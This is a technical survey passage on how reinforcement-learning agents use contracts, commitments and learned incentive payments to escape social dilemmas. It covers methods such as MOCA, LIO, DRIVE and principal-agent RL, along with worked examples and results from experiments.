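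The agents are no-regret learners, meaning that over a long run each earns on average almost as much as it would have from the best single action in hindsight. Many algorithms have this property, and in the long run all of them almost never play an action when another is strictly better in every case.

Without payments, no-regret learners in the running example both defect and earn 1 each. If user 1's agent pays 1.1 whenever its partner cooperates, the partner learns to cooperate while user 1's agent continues to defect. User 1 then earns 2.9 and user 2 earns 1.1, so making no payments is not an equilibrium between the users. Total welfare doubles to 4, still below the 6 from mutual cooperation. User 1 could achieve mutual cooperation by also making its own agent pay a penalty for defecting, but user 1 would then earn only 1.9.

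User 2 now has a reason to offer a payment in return, and promises of just over 1 on both sides would lead both agents to cooperate. If the temptation payoff is 5, however, user 1 earns 3.9 as the only payer and would earn less if user 2's payments led both agents to cooperate. Kolumbus and colleagues describe how a user can block such payments by having its agent promise the maximum payment whenever that agent cooperates. User 2 can at most refund that amount, and even then user 1's agent gets more by defecting. The cap on payments thus makes the one-sided arrangement stable, with a welfare of 5.

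In some games, no user gains by paying. Kolumbus and colleagues show that a user can profitably pay for an outcome only if welfare rises by more than the other agents' earnings must. Each of those agents must earn at least what it could get by acting selfishly while the others keep to that outcome. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1.3 and the temptation payoff is 1.8, with the other payoffs unchanged. Mutual cooperation would raise welfare by 0.6, but the partner's earnings would have to rise by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. Paying the partner to accept exploitation would leave the payer with at most 0.8, less than it earns from mutual defection. Both users therefore pay nothing, and welfare stays at 2 instead of rising to 2.6.

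Payments work best when the outcome with the highest welfare is already an equilibrium, as in Stag Hunt. User 1 can promise that its agent will pay 2 whenever it defects. Cooperation is then dominant for that agent, and its partner learns to cooperate in response. In the long run neither agent pays anything. If the promise then ended, both agents would still do best by cooperating, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

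With two players, neither user is worse off in any equilibrium than it would be without payments, because each can refund what it receives and cancel its own payments. This protection does not cover larger groups, where payments between some agents can harm others, or people outside the agreement.

Auctions show how large that harm can be. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, Kolumbus and colleagues find an approximate equilibrium in which all but one of the bidders learn to bid zero and the seller earns almost nothing. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, they calculate the best payment for the bidder with the higher value to offer. If two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5, the first pays the second 0.25 each time the second bids zero. The first bidder's average gain rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the second's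 rises from 0 to 0.25. The seller's revenue falls by more than half, and the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the bids and winning rates closely matched these predictions.

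## Training agents to propose, accept and act on contracts

The single-proposer theorem describes agents that already know how everyone will behave under every contract. Learning agents have to discover this while also learning which contracts to propose and accept, and how to play under them. They can miss a contract that would benefit all of them because they judge it before they have learned how everyone will behave under it.

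### Why a good contract can look bad at first

Suppose agent 1 in the running example can offer a contract to pay agent 2 an amount of 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates. Once both agents have learned to respond to these terms, agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 defects, and each finishes with 2. Both gain from signing, because without the contract both defect and each gets 1.

At the start of training, however, each agent cooperates half the time with or without a contract. Agent 1 earns 2 on average without the contract but only 1 with it, because it pays out 1 on average for cooperation it would get anyway. The table shows agent 1's expected reward when one-parameter learners practise separately with and without the contract, at a learning rate of 1.

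| Updates in each condition | With the contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Long run | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The contract overtakes the alternative after five updates, but the agents reach that point only if agent 1 keeps proposing a contract that has lowered its reward every time so far. If it stops after one or two attempts, agent 2 never learns to respond to the payment, and agent 1 never observes that the contract can raise its reward. The wait is likely to be much longer in Cleanup, because an agent that pays for cleaning benefits only when apples grow back and it eats some.

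### Practice before negotiation

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* deals with this problem through a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. It separates learning to play from learning to negotiate:

1. In the practice phase, nobody proposes or accepts anything. The training program draws a contract at random from the contract space and imposes it, and the agents learn to play under it. Each agent's policy takes the contract as an input, so the agent can behave differently under different terms.
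2. In the negotiation phase, the program freezes the way the agents play. They now learn only which contracts to propose and which to accept.

The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single policy learns to serve many different reward functions. Each contract amounts to a different reward function. In the example above, drawing contracts at random would give the agents practice both with and without the payment, even if the payment looked unattractive at first. When agent 1 then chose a proposal, it would compare 2 with 1.

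Practising on randomly drawn contracts works only if the contract space is small. When a contract is a single number, such as the size of a fine, agents that have practised with a fine of 1.4 know roughly what to do with a fine of 1.5. But when a contract sets a separate payment for every state and action, a random draw is unlikely to produce a useful one. It would get the direction of just 20 payments right about once in a million attempts.

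The practice phase also requires someone with the authority to impose contracts on every agent during training. That is easy in a simulation, but if the agents belong to different owners, those owners would first have to agree to train them together.

### Asking only some of the agents

Large groups are slow to learn unanimous consent. If each of seven agents independently accepts half of all proposals, all seven accept only one in 128 on average.

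In the negotiation phase, MOCA therefore counts the answers of only a sample of the agents, which was two in the experiments. If two agents each accept half the time, both accept about a quarter of proposals. This gives the proposer and the sampled agents far more feedback than requiring every agent to accept.

But this weakens the claim that the agents enter contracts voluntarily. Suppose one of the seven agents would be worse off under a contract and refuses whenever it is asked. If the program draws two of the seven at random, it misses the objector 71 per cent of the time. Even with three objectors, it misses all of them 29 per cent of the time.

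The theorem also relies on every agent's right to refuse. When only a sample of agents is asked to consent, a proposer can gain by taking reward from agents that may not be asked, even if welfare falls. The contracts in these experiments limit this because they apply the same terms to everyone, but those terms can still favour one role over another, as when agents that never clean must transfer reward to those that do. A simple check would be to propose each adopted contract to the whole group and count how often everyone accepts.

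The project's code repository, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes another way to choose a contract. A solver uses the agents' frozen estimates of each contract's value to them to find the contract that maximises welfare among those all the agents would accept. This restores unanimity to the extent that the estimates are accurate. It also removes the self-interested proposer, so a good result would not show that such a proposer can learn to make good offers.

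### Contracts written by hand

The designers wrote a type of contract for each game and let the agents settle the size of the payment. The games included Public Goods, in which each agent decides how much to put into a common pot that grows and is then divided equally. They also included a traffic game, in which an ambulance has to merge into a lane with other cars in its way.

| Game | Who pays, and for what |
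|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | a defector pays the other agent |
| Public Goods | an agent pays the others for what it holds back |
| Harvest | an agent pays the others when it eats an apple where few remain |
| Cleanup | the others pay an agent for each piece of rubbish it cleans up |
| Merging traffic | the ambulance pays cars that let it go ahead, in proportion to distance |

These terms already contain much of the solution. Someone knew that the orchard in Harvest recovers slowly where apples are sparse, and so decided to charge for eating there. The agents only have to discover how much to pay to change the behaviour that harms the group, because the terms already identify it. The environment must also be able to count pieces of rubbish or measure how many apples surround the one just eaten.

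In the later paper *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran MOCA on a Prisoner's Dilemma without a contract space designed for the game. The agents found no contract that both would accept and settled on mutual defection within a few iterations. This doesn't contradict the original results, because the experiment, which was run to test a rival method, removed something that MOCA relies on. But it suggests that practice under random contracts cannot make up for a poorly chosen contract space.

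### How contracts compared with gifts

The experiments, published in 2023, used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per condition. Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with four alternatives:

- separate training, in which each agent learns alone and there are no transfers;
- gifting;
- joint training, in which a single controller chooses every agent's action to maximise welfare;
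- contracts without MOCA, in which the agents learn to negotiate and play at the same time.

Joint training removes the conflict of interest, but the welfare it achieves in practice is not necessarily an upper limit, because the controller has to search a large number of joint actions. If each of eight agents has only five possible moves, it must choose among 390,625 combinations at every step.

MOCA generally led to higher welfare than separate training or gifting. Contracts without MOCA failed in the larger Cleanup games. The comparison between contracts with and without MOCA is the most informative, because the agents had the same kind of contract available and differed only in how they learned to use it. The result supports the explanation of why good contracts look bad at first.

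MOCA also had failures, including one in Public Goods, where there is little theoretical reason to expect trouble. If the game multiplies contributions by k and splits the total equally among n agents, contributing one more unit lowers an agent's payoff by 1 − k/n. A contract that charges more than this for each unit held back makes full contribution a dominant action. Since a suitable contract exists, a poor result there points to a difficulty in learning.

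Contracts also gave no apparent advantage in Harvest with two agents. The agents may have had little need for a contract, since small groups in Willis and colleagues' later version of Harvest kept the apples growing without any transfers.

The contracts bound agents to pay and specified which behaviour to pay for, while the gifts did neither, so the comparison with gifting doesn't show how much each advantage mattered. To separate them, one could let agents make gifts only to those that had just cleaned the river, while keeping the gifts voluntary. One could also impose the best contract from the start, to measure how much the negotiation adds.

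In their 2024 journal version, Haupt and colleagues again present MOCA as a remedy for exploration problems and test it in the same kinds of games. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves larger groups to future work. The eight-agent results are therefore the largest test of the method so far in this line of work.

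### What freezing the agents leaves untested

MOCA offers partial evidence on the continued-learning test. During practice, the agents keep updating while contracts are in force, and they learn to cooperate when the terms make it worthwhile. During negotiation, they keep changing what they propose and accept, but their play stays fixed, so proposals, acceptances and play never all adapt at the same time.

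An agent's decision to accept a contract depends on what would happen if it refused. The practice phase covers many contracts, but if the agents kept learning to play after reaching an agreement, nearly all their new experience would come from the contract they had chosen. A neural network that learns from one kind of situation can lose what it learned in others, so the agents' behaviour without a contract might change even though they rarely played without one.

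In the running example, such a change might do no harm. Suppose two agents have agreed on a fine, each earns 3, and each would earn 1 after a refusal. If cooperation learned under the fine spread to their play without it, they might each earn close to 3 after a refusal. The contract would then seem to add almost nothing, and some agents might start to refuse it. They would drift back to defection, find that refusing again earned them less than signing, and perhaps sign again. An experiment in which nothing is frozen could test whether learners would settle down or keep cycling.

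### Commitments that agents learn all at once

Zhu and colleagues come closer to such an experiment. In their method, differentiable commitment learning, agents make binding commitments to actions but don't pay one another. At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself, then sees the combined proposal and decides whether to commit to it. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions; otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

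Each agent has separate policies for proposing, committing and acting without a commitment, and it updates all of them together. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it accounts for how they affect the other agents' willingness to commit. It calculates this effect from the other agents' actual policies in the centralised version of the method, but estimates those policies from their behaviour in the decentralised version.

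Binding actions avoid the problem that MOCA was built to solve, at least in a one-shot game. If both agents in the running example commit to cooperate, each gets 3 immediately, because neither has to learn how to respond to a payment. At the start of training, play without a commitment is worth 2, so committing gains an agent 1. This gain rises to 2 as uncommitted play drifts towards defection, whereas the contract with payments at first looked like a loss.

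Over ten runs of a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. The decentralised version fluctuated more before reaching the same result. The agents also learned to reject any proposal that required them to cooperate while the other agent defected.

When not bound by a commitment, the agents came to defect constantly. Cooperation lasted to the end of training with every part of the system able to adapt, but these agents would defect at once if commitments became unavailable. When a fine is withdrawn, by contrast, cooperation declines slowly.

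The update for the uncommitted policy uses only the steps at which someone declines. Once the agents agree almost every time, that policy has almost no data to learn from and barely changes, even though its training is never switched off.

Commitments to single steps cannot resolve every dilemma. Zhu and colleagues describe a game in which one agent gets 2 and the other loses 1 if they choose different actions, while both get 0 if they choose the same one. No single step gives both agents more than 0. A payment of 1.5 from the winner to the loser would leave each with 0.5, but this method has no payments. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments over several steps, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each a total of 1 every two steps.

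### Unanimity in a group of ten

The same researchers trained groups of two, three, five and ten agents in a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.5. In the group of ten, an agent that puts in 1 gets back only 0.15. Even so, the agents agreed on more than 99 per cent of joint proposals, averaged over five runs, and most of them learned to propose contributing. Every agent had to commit for a proposal to take effect, so large groups can learn to consent unanimously without sampling, at least in a game this simple.

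The agents in these larger groups were helped by an extra term in the training objective, which penalises an agent's proposals whenever the combined plan would leave any agent worse off than acting freely. Zhu and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise self-interest, because every agent can still refuse. That is true of the decision to commit, but a purely selfish agent would be willing to propose a plan that harmed another if there were any chance of its being accepted, and the penalty trains agents not to. Training therefore builds some concern for others into the agents' proposals.

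### A principal that learns what to pay

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) avoids the limitation of a hand-written contract by having an outside party, called the principal, learn the terms and make the payments from its own reward. At each step, the principal observes the state and offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses an action. Payments can't be negative, so the agent doesn't need a right of refusal to protect it from being charged.

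The principal may see only the outcome, not the agent's action. In an example from the paper, a good outcome happens 90 per cent of the time if the agent makes an effort, which costs it 0.8, and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The principal gains 14/9, or about 1.56, from a good outcome.

With a payment of b for a good outcome, the agent gets 0.9b − 0.8 on average if it makes the effort and 0.1b if it doesn't. In a single step, the effort is worthwhile once b reaches 1. At b = 1, the principal earns 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing. It pays the agent 0.9 on average, 0.1 more than the effort costs, because it cannot tell whether a good outcome came from effort or luck.

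For games with many steps, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best response to the principal's current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. In a game of T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The last step doesn't depend on anything later, so the method gets it right early, and each further round can settle the step before.

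When the rules of the game are unknown, deep Q-learning replaces exact calculation. Ivanov and colleagues trained the principal with access to the agent's learning problem, then tested its contracts on an agent whose workings the principal could not access. They applied this to the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps and collect red and blue coins. Each agent gains five times as much from a coin of its own colour as from one of the other colour, so welfare is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. With the same total subsidy, the learned contracts led to significantly higher welfare than a simple payment rule modelled on the hand-written contracts.

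This result shows that a principal can learn to direct payments better than a simple fixed rule does, but not that agents would fund such a scheme themselves, since the money comes from outside. The final test also has the opposite gap to MOCA's, because the agents respond to the principal's contracts while the contracts stay fixed. The principal and the agents therefore do not adapt to each other.

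In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026), the principal avoids judging contracts too early by evaluating each one only after a full round of training the agents under it. This takes more computation, so the principal tries only 20 contracts in total and uses a statistical model to choose which to try next.

One experiment used a version of Cleanup in which five agents harvest apples and the principal can recruit up to five more to clean the river. A tax on the harvesters' rewards pays the cleaners. Across five runs, the best contract had all five cleaners and a 4 per cent tax. The average harvester's return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, while a cleaner earned 0.28.

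The contract met its condition that recruits earn at least zero, but nearly all the gain went to the harvesters, much as a single proposer would keep the gain for itself. Because the margin was so narrow, a small change in the agents' behavior if learning continued could push a cleaner's return below zero, and the contract would no longer be worth accepting.

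## Incentives one agent learns in order to change another's behaviour

A contract fixes its payments before play, so the payer cannot adjust them as the recipient learns. An agent that makes no commitment can change its payments after every episode, but it needs a way to work out their effect. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for this called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

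A LIO agent has a policy, which chooses its actions in the game as usual, and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and returns a reward for each of them, between zero and a cap. Because it receives the actions before setting the rewards, it can reward cooperation and not defection, which a gift chosen at the same time as the recipient's action cannot do.

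LIO also trains the giver's incentive function on how the rewards it gives change the recipient's next policy update, and on how the updated policy affects the giver's own return. When giving is instead an ordinary action, giving lowers the giver's return in the current episode, and the benefit usually comes too late to count in that episode.

### One cycle of learning

Each cycle has four steps:

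1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient gets its environment reward plus any incentives from the others.
2. Each recipient j updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ, using this combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver i takes its environment return from the second episode and adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have made this return higher.

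The adjustment in the last step follows from the chain rule:

∂Jᵢ/∂φᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂φᵢ)ᵀ × ∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ

Here Jᵢ is the giver's expected environment return in the second episode, φᵢ stands for the parameters of its incentive function, and the sum runs over all the other agents j. The first factor measures how the recipient's updated parameters would have changed if the incentive function had been slightly different. The second measures how the giver's return depends on those parameters. (The ᵀ marks a transpose, which lines the two factors up for multiplication.)

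The giver can calculate the first factor because the recipient's update is itself a formula. For a policy-gradient learner it is

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + η × Σₜ Gₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ),

where η is the learning rate, πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the recipient takes action aₜ when it observes oₜ at step t, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θⱼ, and Gₜ is the discounted reward the recipient collects from step t onwards. Incentives are part of Gₜ, so a larger payment for an action makes the recipient's update favour that action more. The giver estimates the second factor from the second episode, as an ordinary policy gradient of its own return with respect to another agent's policy. An outside planner can use the same gradient with a different goal.

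### The calculation in the running example

Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount x whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 has the single parameter θ₂ used earlier, with p₂ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ₂)). The payment changes the slope of agent 2's expected reward in p₂ from −1 to x − 1, so its update is

θ̂₂ = θ₂ + η × p₂(1 − p₂) × (x − 1).

Let θ₂ be 0, η be 1 and x be 0.5. Agent 2 cooperates half the time in the first episode. Its update then gives θ̂₂ = −0.125, so it cooperates 46.9 per cent of the time in the second episode. The derivative of θ̂₂ with respect to x is p₂(1 − p₂), or 0.25. Agent 1's expected reward is 1 − p₁ + 3p₂, and its derivative with respect to θ̂₂ is 3 × 0.469 × 0.531, or 0.747. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the derivative of agent 1's expected reward with respect to x, which is 0.187.

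If agent 1 also uses a learning rate of 1 and ignores the cost of paying, it raises x from 0.5 to 0.687. It does so because cooperation, although it fell in this cycle, would have fallen less with a larger payment. Over the next few cycles x passes 1, and agent 2 starts to cooperate more. For a payment that rewards defection, the product is −0.187, so agent 1 reduces that payment.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent raises the reward it gives the other for cooperating and lowers the reward it gives for defecting, until the difference exceeds what the other gains by defecting. The proof ignores any loss to the agent giving the rewards, so it applies to agents that lose nothing by giving them.

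### Who bears the cost

An incentive in LIO adds to the recipient's reward, but the giver's policy learns from a reward that does not fall by the same amount. Yang and colleagues justify this by saying that the policy does not decide what to pay, so it would be wrong to penalise it for the payments. They charge the incentive function instead, which maximises

(environment return in the second episode) − α × (incentives given in the first episode),

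where α is a weight that the designer chooses. As Kong and colleagues point out, the incentives do not come out of the giver's own reward, so they are not zero-sum.

| Game | Cap on each incentive | How the incentive function counts the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | not at all (α = 0) |
| Escape Room | 2 | α = 1, but in separate updates with a tenth of the learning rate |
| Cleanup | 2 | α = 0.0001 |

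In Cleanup, a reward of 2 is worth two apples to the agent that receives it, but it counts as a loss of 0.0002 apples in the giver's incentive function.

The running example shows why the weight has to be so small. Raising x increases agent 1's expected payment at a rate of 0.5, but increases its return after the next update at a rate of only 0.187. If the cost had full weight, agent 1 would therefore stop paying. But agent 2's new parameter carries over to later rounds, and if the change lasted, the gain would cover the cost within three rounds. LIO doesn't count those later gains because it considers only one update ahead.

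The gain from a single update is also smaller when the recipient's learning rate is lower. At a rate of 0.001, the agent in this example would give an incentive only if α were below about 0.0004. Yang and colleagues found that weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, and that too large a weight drove the incentives to zero before they could have an effect. They suggest adjusting the weight during training, or differentiating through several consecutive updates by the recipient.

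Putting a small weight on the giver's spending makes up for the short horizon, but it also makes the giver nearly indifferent to how much it spends. The welfare figures for LIO count only environment reward, so they can be compared with those for zero-sum gifts. But they do not show that agents would learn to make the same payments if the full cost counted against them, even where doing so would be profitable.

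### Experiments from 2020

Yang and colleagues first tested LIO in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Over 20 runs, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation, with a joint reward near −2 per round, the best possible in that game. This matched LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent chooses its actions by considering how they will change the other agent's next update.

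When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent instead paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself, for a joint reward near −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection. Kolumbus and colleagues found the same one-sided arrangement in theory, with payers that bear the full cost. The two LIO agents therefore both cooperated because each was paying the other to do so, not because LIO makes its user cooperative.

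The researchers designed the game Escape Room to require a division of labour. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving unless the door is open, so a self-interested agent has no reason to pull the lever. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents, when one must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two must pull it.

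| Method, 20 runs each | Result in Escape Room |
|---|---|
| LIO | close to 9 with two agents and 8 with three |
| LIO with an estimated model of the others | solved both versions, more slowly |
| Policy gradient without giving | negative total return |
| Policy gradient with "give" actions | sometimes solved, with large differences between runs |
| LOLA with "give" actions | sometimes solved, with large differences between runs |

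Yang and colleagues also tested a giver that kept its gifting behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and then learned from the average result. In this version of the task, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The giver improved steadily, though much more slowly than LIO. This supports their view that gifting fails largely because the benefit arrives too late for the giver to learn from it.

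In Cleanup, two agents played on small maps for 50 steps per episode, with five runs per method. The LIO agents collected far more apples than agents with "give" actions or agents with a built-in dislike of inequality, and came close to a central controller trained on their joint reward. With LIO, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Agents without LIO learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

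One of the gifting baselines in Cleanup also saw which agents had fired the cleaning beam, so better information alone does not explain why LIO did better. However, agents with "give" actions lost as much reward as they gave, while LIO agents lost less than they gave. Deducting the full amount from LIO agents, or reducing the gifting agents' deduction to match, would show how much of the difference comes from differentiating through the recipient's update.

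The agents kept updating their policies and incentive functions throughout these experiments, so cooperation passed the continued-learning test for as long as training ran. In one Cleanup experiment, however, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while around episode 30,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to incentives for the wrong actions.

### When the giver misjudges how the recipient learns

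In the basic form of LIO, the giver has direct access to the recipient's policy parameters and update. In another version, the giver estimates these instead. At the end of each episode, it fits a policy to the recipient's observed actions, then calculates how a policy-gradient update would change that policy. This still requires access to the recipient's observations and rewards, and knowledge that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Independent agents with different owners might not share any of this information.

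The giver can be wrong about the recipient's learning rule even if its estimate of the current policy is accurate. In the running example, a giver that assumes a learning rate of 1 when the true rate is 0.1 overestimates a payment's effect on the next update by a factor of about ten. If the recipient does not learn and cooperates half the time whatever it is paid, the giver still predicts that a larger payment will make it cooperate more. The giver observes in each new episode that the recipient has not changed, but the method does not compare the prediction with the result to correct the model.

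LIO's cooperation can also deteriorate when rewards change during training. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) retested LIO in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest with twelve agents, and the Coin Game with two and four agents, running each method 20 times. With the original payoffs, LIO reached high cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then scaled or shifted everyone's rewards during training, in ways that preserved the dilemma except briefly when rewards came close to zero. LIO's cooperation held up in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated significantly in the other three settings.

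The cap on incentives partly explains why cooperation fell when rewards grew. In one schedule, rewards grow steadily to five times their original size. Halfway through, an agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 3 instead of 1, so an incentive capped at 3, as in Yang and colleagues' work, can no longer exceed the agent's loss. But the cap cannot explain why cooperation also fell when rewards shrank. Altmann and colleagues attribute the failures to learned incentives being tied to the absolute size of the rewards, and note that the incentive function needs time and experience to adapt.

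LIO can sustain cooperation while agents keep learning in a fixed game, but this test suggests it can't do so reliably when the payoffs drift. Kong and colleagues had earlier found that LIO did poorly in four grid worlds. Both tests come from researchers promoting a rival method. Kong and colleagues also used larger groups in Cleanup than the original test did and had agents walk to the waste to remove it, so their result doesn't directly contradict the original one.

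DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues propose, calculates incentives from the agents' rewards instead of learning them. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that figure. The reply is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. In the running example, an agent that repeatedly exploits a cooperator reports 4 and gets a reply of −4. It ends up with 0 and its partner with 4, which makes cooperation dominant. If all payoffs double, the transfer doubles too. In the experiments, DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under three of the four schedules and recovered quickly from occasional dips under the fourth.

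But DRIVE depends on honest replies. If two agents have both been cooperating, each reports 3 and should get a reply of 0. An agent that replied −1 instead would take 1 from its partner. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

### Recipients that hold out for more

A recipient can also mislead a giver that learns what incentives to give. LIO assumes that recipients respond to incentives without considering how their behaviour will affect the incentives they receive later.

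Suppose agent 1 in the running example always defects and uses a cost weight of 0.01. It raises the payment until agent 2 cooperates about 94 per cent of the time, and lowers it above that level because it has little to gain from further cooperation. If agent 2 is an ordinary learner, it cooperates more and more while the payment exceeds 1, so it eventually passes that level and agent 1 starts to reduce the payment.

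If agent 2 were strategic, it could instead hold its cooperation at 80 per cent. Agent 1 would keep predicting that a larger payment will bring more cooperation, so it would raise the payment to the cap. With a cap of 3, agent 2 would average 2.6 per round, of which 2.4 comes from payments. Agent 1 would get 3.4 from the game but keep only 1 after payments, the same as from mutual defection, so agent 2 would take the whole gain. Agent 1 would have no reason to stop paying, because it counts payments at a hundredth of their value.

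*Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) mentions a similar tactic only as a possibility: a follower rejects offers so that the leader improves them. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), a regulator estimates an agent's profile from its choices and sets incentives to match. The agent can imitate another profile, which makes some of its choices worse but may bring it better incentives later.

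Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how much the party setting the incentives can lose from such behaviour. In their game, a leader announces how it will learn a follower's private type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower can shift the leader's estimate by departing from its best immediate response, but this reduces its own payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the departure. Its manipulation budget C limits the expected total of these squared departures over T rounds.

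The leader's regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had known the type. For the best learning policy, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

Without manipulation, regret over T rounds grows as log T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and the average loss does not shrink to zero. The proof uses the fact that when a leader can tell similar types apart, one type gains by imitating another. Some manipulation can help the leader, as in an example where it partly cancels a bias in the leader's learning rule.

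This game has one leader, one follower and a fixed form of incentive, and the leader estimates the follower's type instead of differentiating through the follower's update. It therefore supports the general worry about strategic recipients but doesn't measure how vulnerable LIO is to them. Yang and colleagues trained LIO with recipients that learned from their rewards and did not plan around the giver's learning.

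One of the researchers' checks suggests that a recipient might not need to plan in order to exploit the incentives. At intervals during training in Cleanup, they paired the apple-eating agent with scripted partners. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the agent gave significantly more reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner had learned to clean successfully, and the researchers suggest that the change was due to forgetting in the incentive function. A partner still seeking easy reward could have learned to collect it without cleaning anything.

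### Givers that mislead recipients

An agent that gives rewards may use them to exploit the others. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews how agents could misuse the power to reward one another. In its Harvest example, an agent with unlimited rewards to give rewards the others for exploring less of the map. They learn to stay away from the apples, and the giver keeps most of the apples for itself or even uses up the stock. The review contains no experiments, so this failure is hypothetical.

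An agent can more easily induce others to leave the apples alone when giving incentives takes little from its own reward. If the full amount came out of its own reward, the others would at least receive something of value in return. Under LIO's accounting, the giver could offer them more than the apples are worth to them while losing almost nothing itself, and the group's total environment reward could fall.

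LIO recipients cannot refuse an incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest letting them accept incentives selectively, and Chelărescu proposes that they consider the giver's reputation. Being able to refuse may not be enough to protect a simple learner, because LIO's incentives are never negative, so accepting one never lowers its immediate reward. The harm comes from the behaviour the incentive encourages, and to detect it the recipient would have to compare its long-run return from the environment with and without that behaviour.

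In the version of Escape Room with fixed roles, the agent that receives incentives can end up worse off. The agent at the lever loses 1 by moving and can never earn anything from the environment, so it needs an incentive of more than 1 to gain from helping. A LIO agent at the door quickly brought the total return close to 9. Yet the lever agent's average reward, including incentives, was below the zero it would have earned by standing still.

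Yang and colleagues explain that the giver did not have to keep offering incentives above 1. After learning to cooperate in the early episodes, the lever agent explored less and less, so it might not return to standing still even when the incentives no longer made up for what it lost by cooperating. It kept cooperating when stopping would have earned it more reward, because it was slow to relearn.

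Yang and colleagues did not run the removal test, in which the incentives are switched off while the agents go on learning, so their results are only weak evidence on it. In the version of Escape Room where any agent could take either role, agents that ended up at the lever were still receiving incentives at the end of training. Altmann and colleagues argue that mutual defection would again become a possible equilibrium if all exchange stopped under DRIVE, but they did not test this either.

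## Incentives set by a learned planner

A LIO agent learns which rewards to give other agents in order to raise its own return, sometimes at their expense. A planner can learn in much the same way to raise the welfare of the whole group. Baumann and colleagues built such a planner in 2018. It does not play the game itself. After each round, it sees what every agent did and adds a reward or penalty, up to a fixed limit, to each agent's payoff.

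If its payments had no limit, the planner could pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards. Each agent in the running example would then receive the group's welfare: 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would earn an agent 2 more than defecting, whatever the other agent did. But the planner would pay out 6 in every round of mutual cooperation, as much as the agents earn from the game. A planner that learns can look for smaller payments that still lead the agents to cooperate.

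### Why ordinary reinforcement learning gets a poor signal

Suppose both agents in the running example cooperate with probability p₁ = p₂ = 0.25. Expected welfare in that round is 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂ = 3 regardless of how much the planner pays, because welfare counts only rewards from the game and the agents have already acted when the payments arrive.

The planner's payments change the agents' behavior only through the agents' next updates, so the return in an episode is unrelated to what the planner paid in it. Any connection that a reinforcement learner finds between the two is due to chance. The results of the payments appear in later episodes, mixed with the effects of later payments. If the planner also bears the cost of paying, the only thing it can consistently learn within an episode is to pay less.

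Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave. Only one of eight runs with an ordinary reinforcement learner as planner succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for training settings. They argue that such a planner can learn only if it happens to repeat an incentive that helped in an earlier episode.

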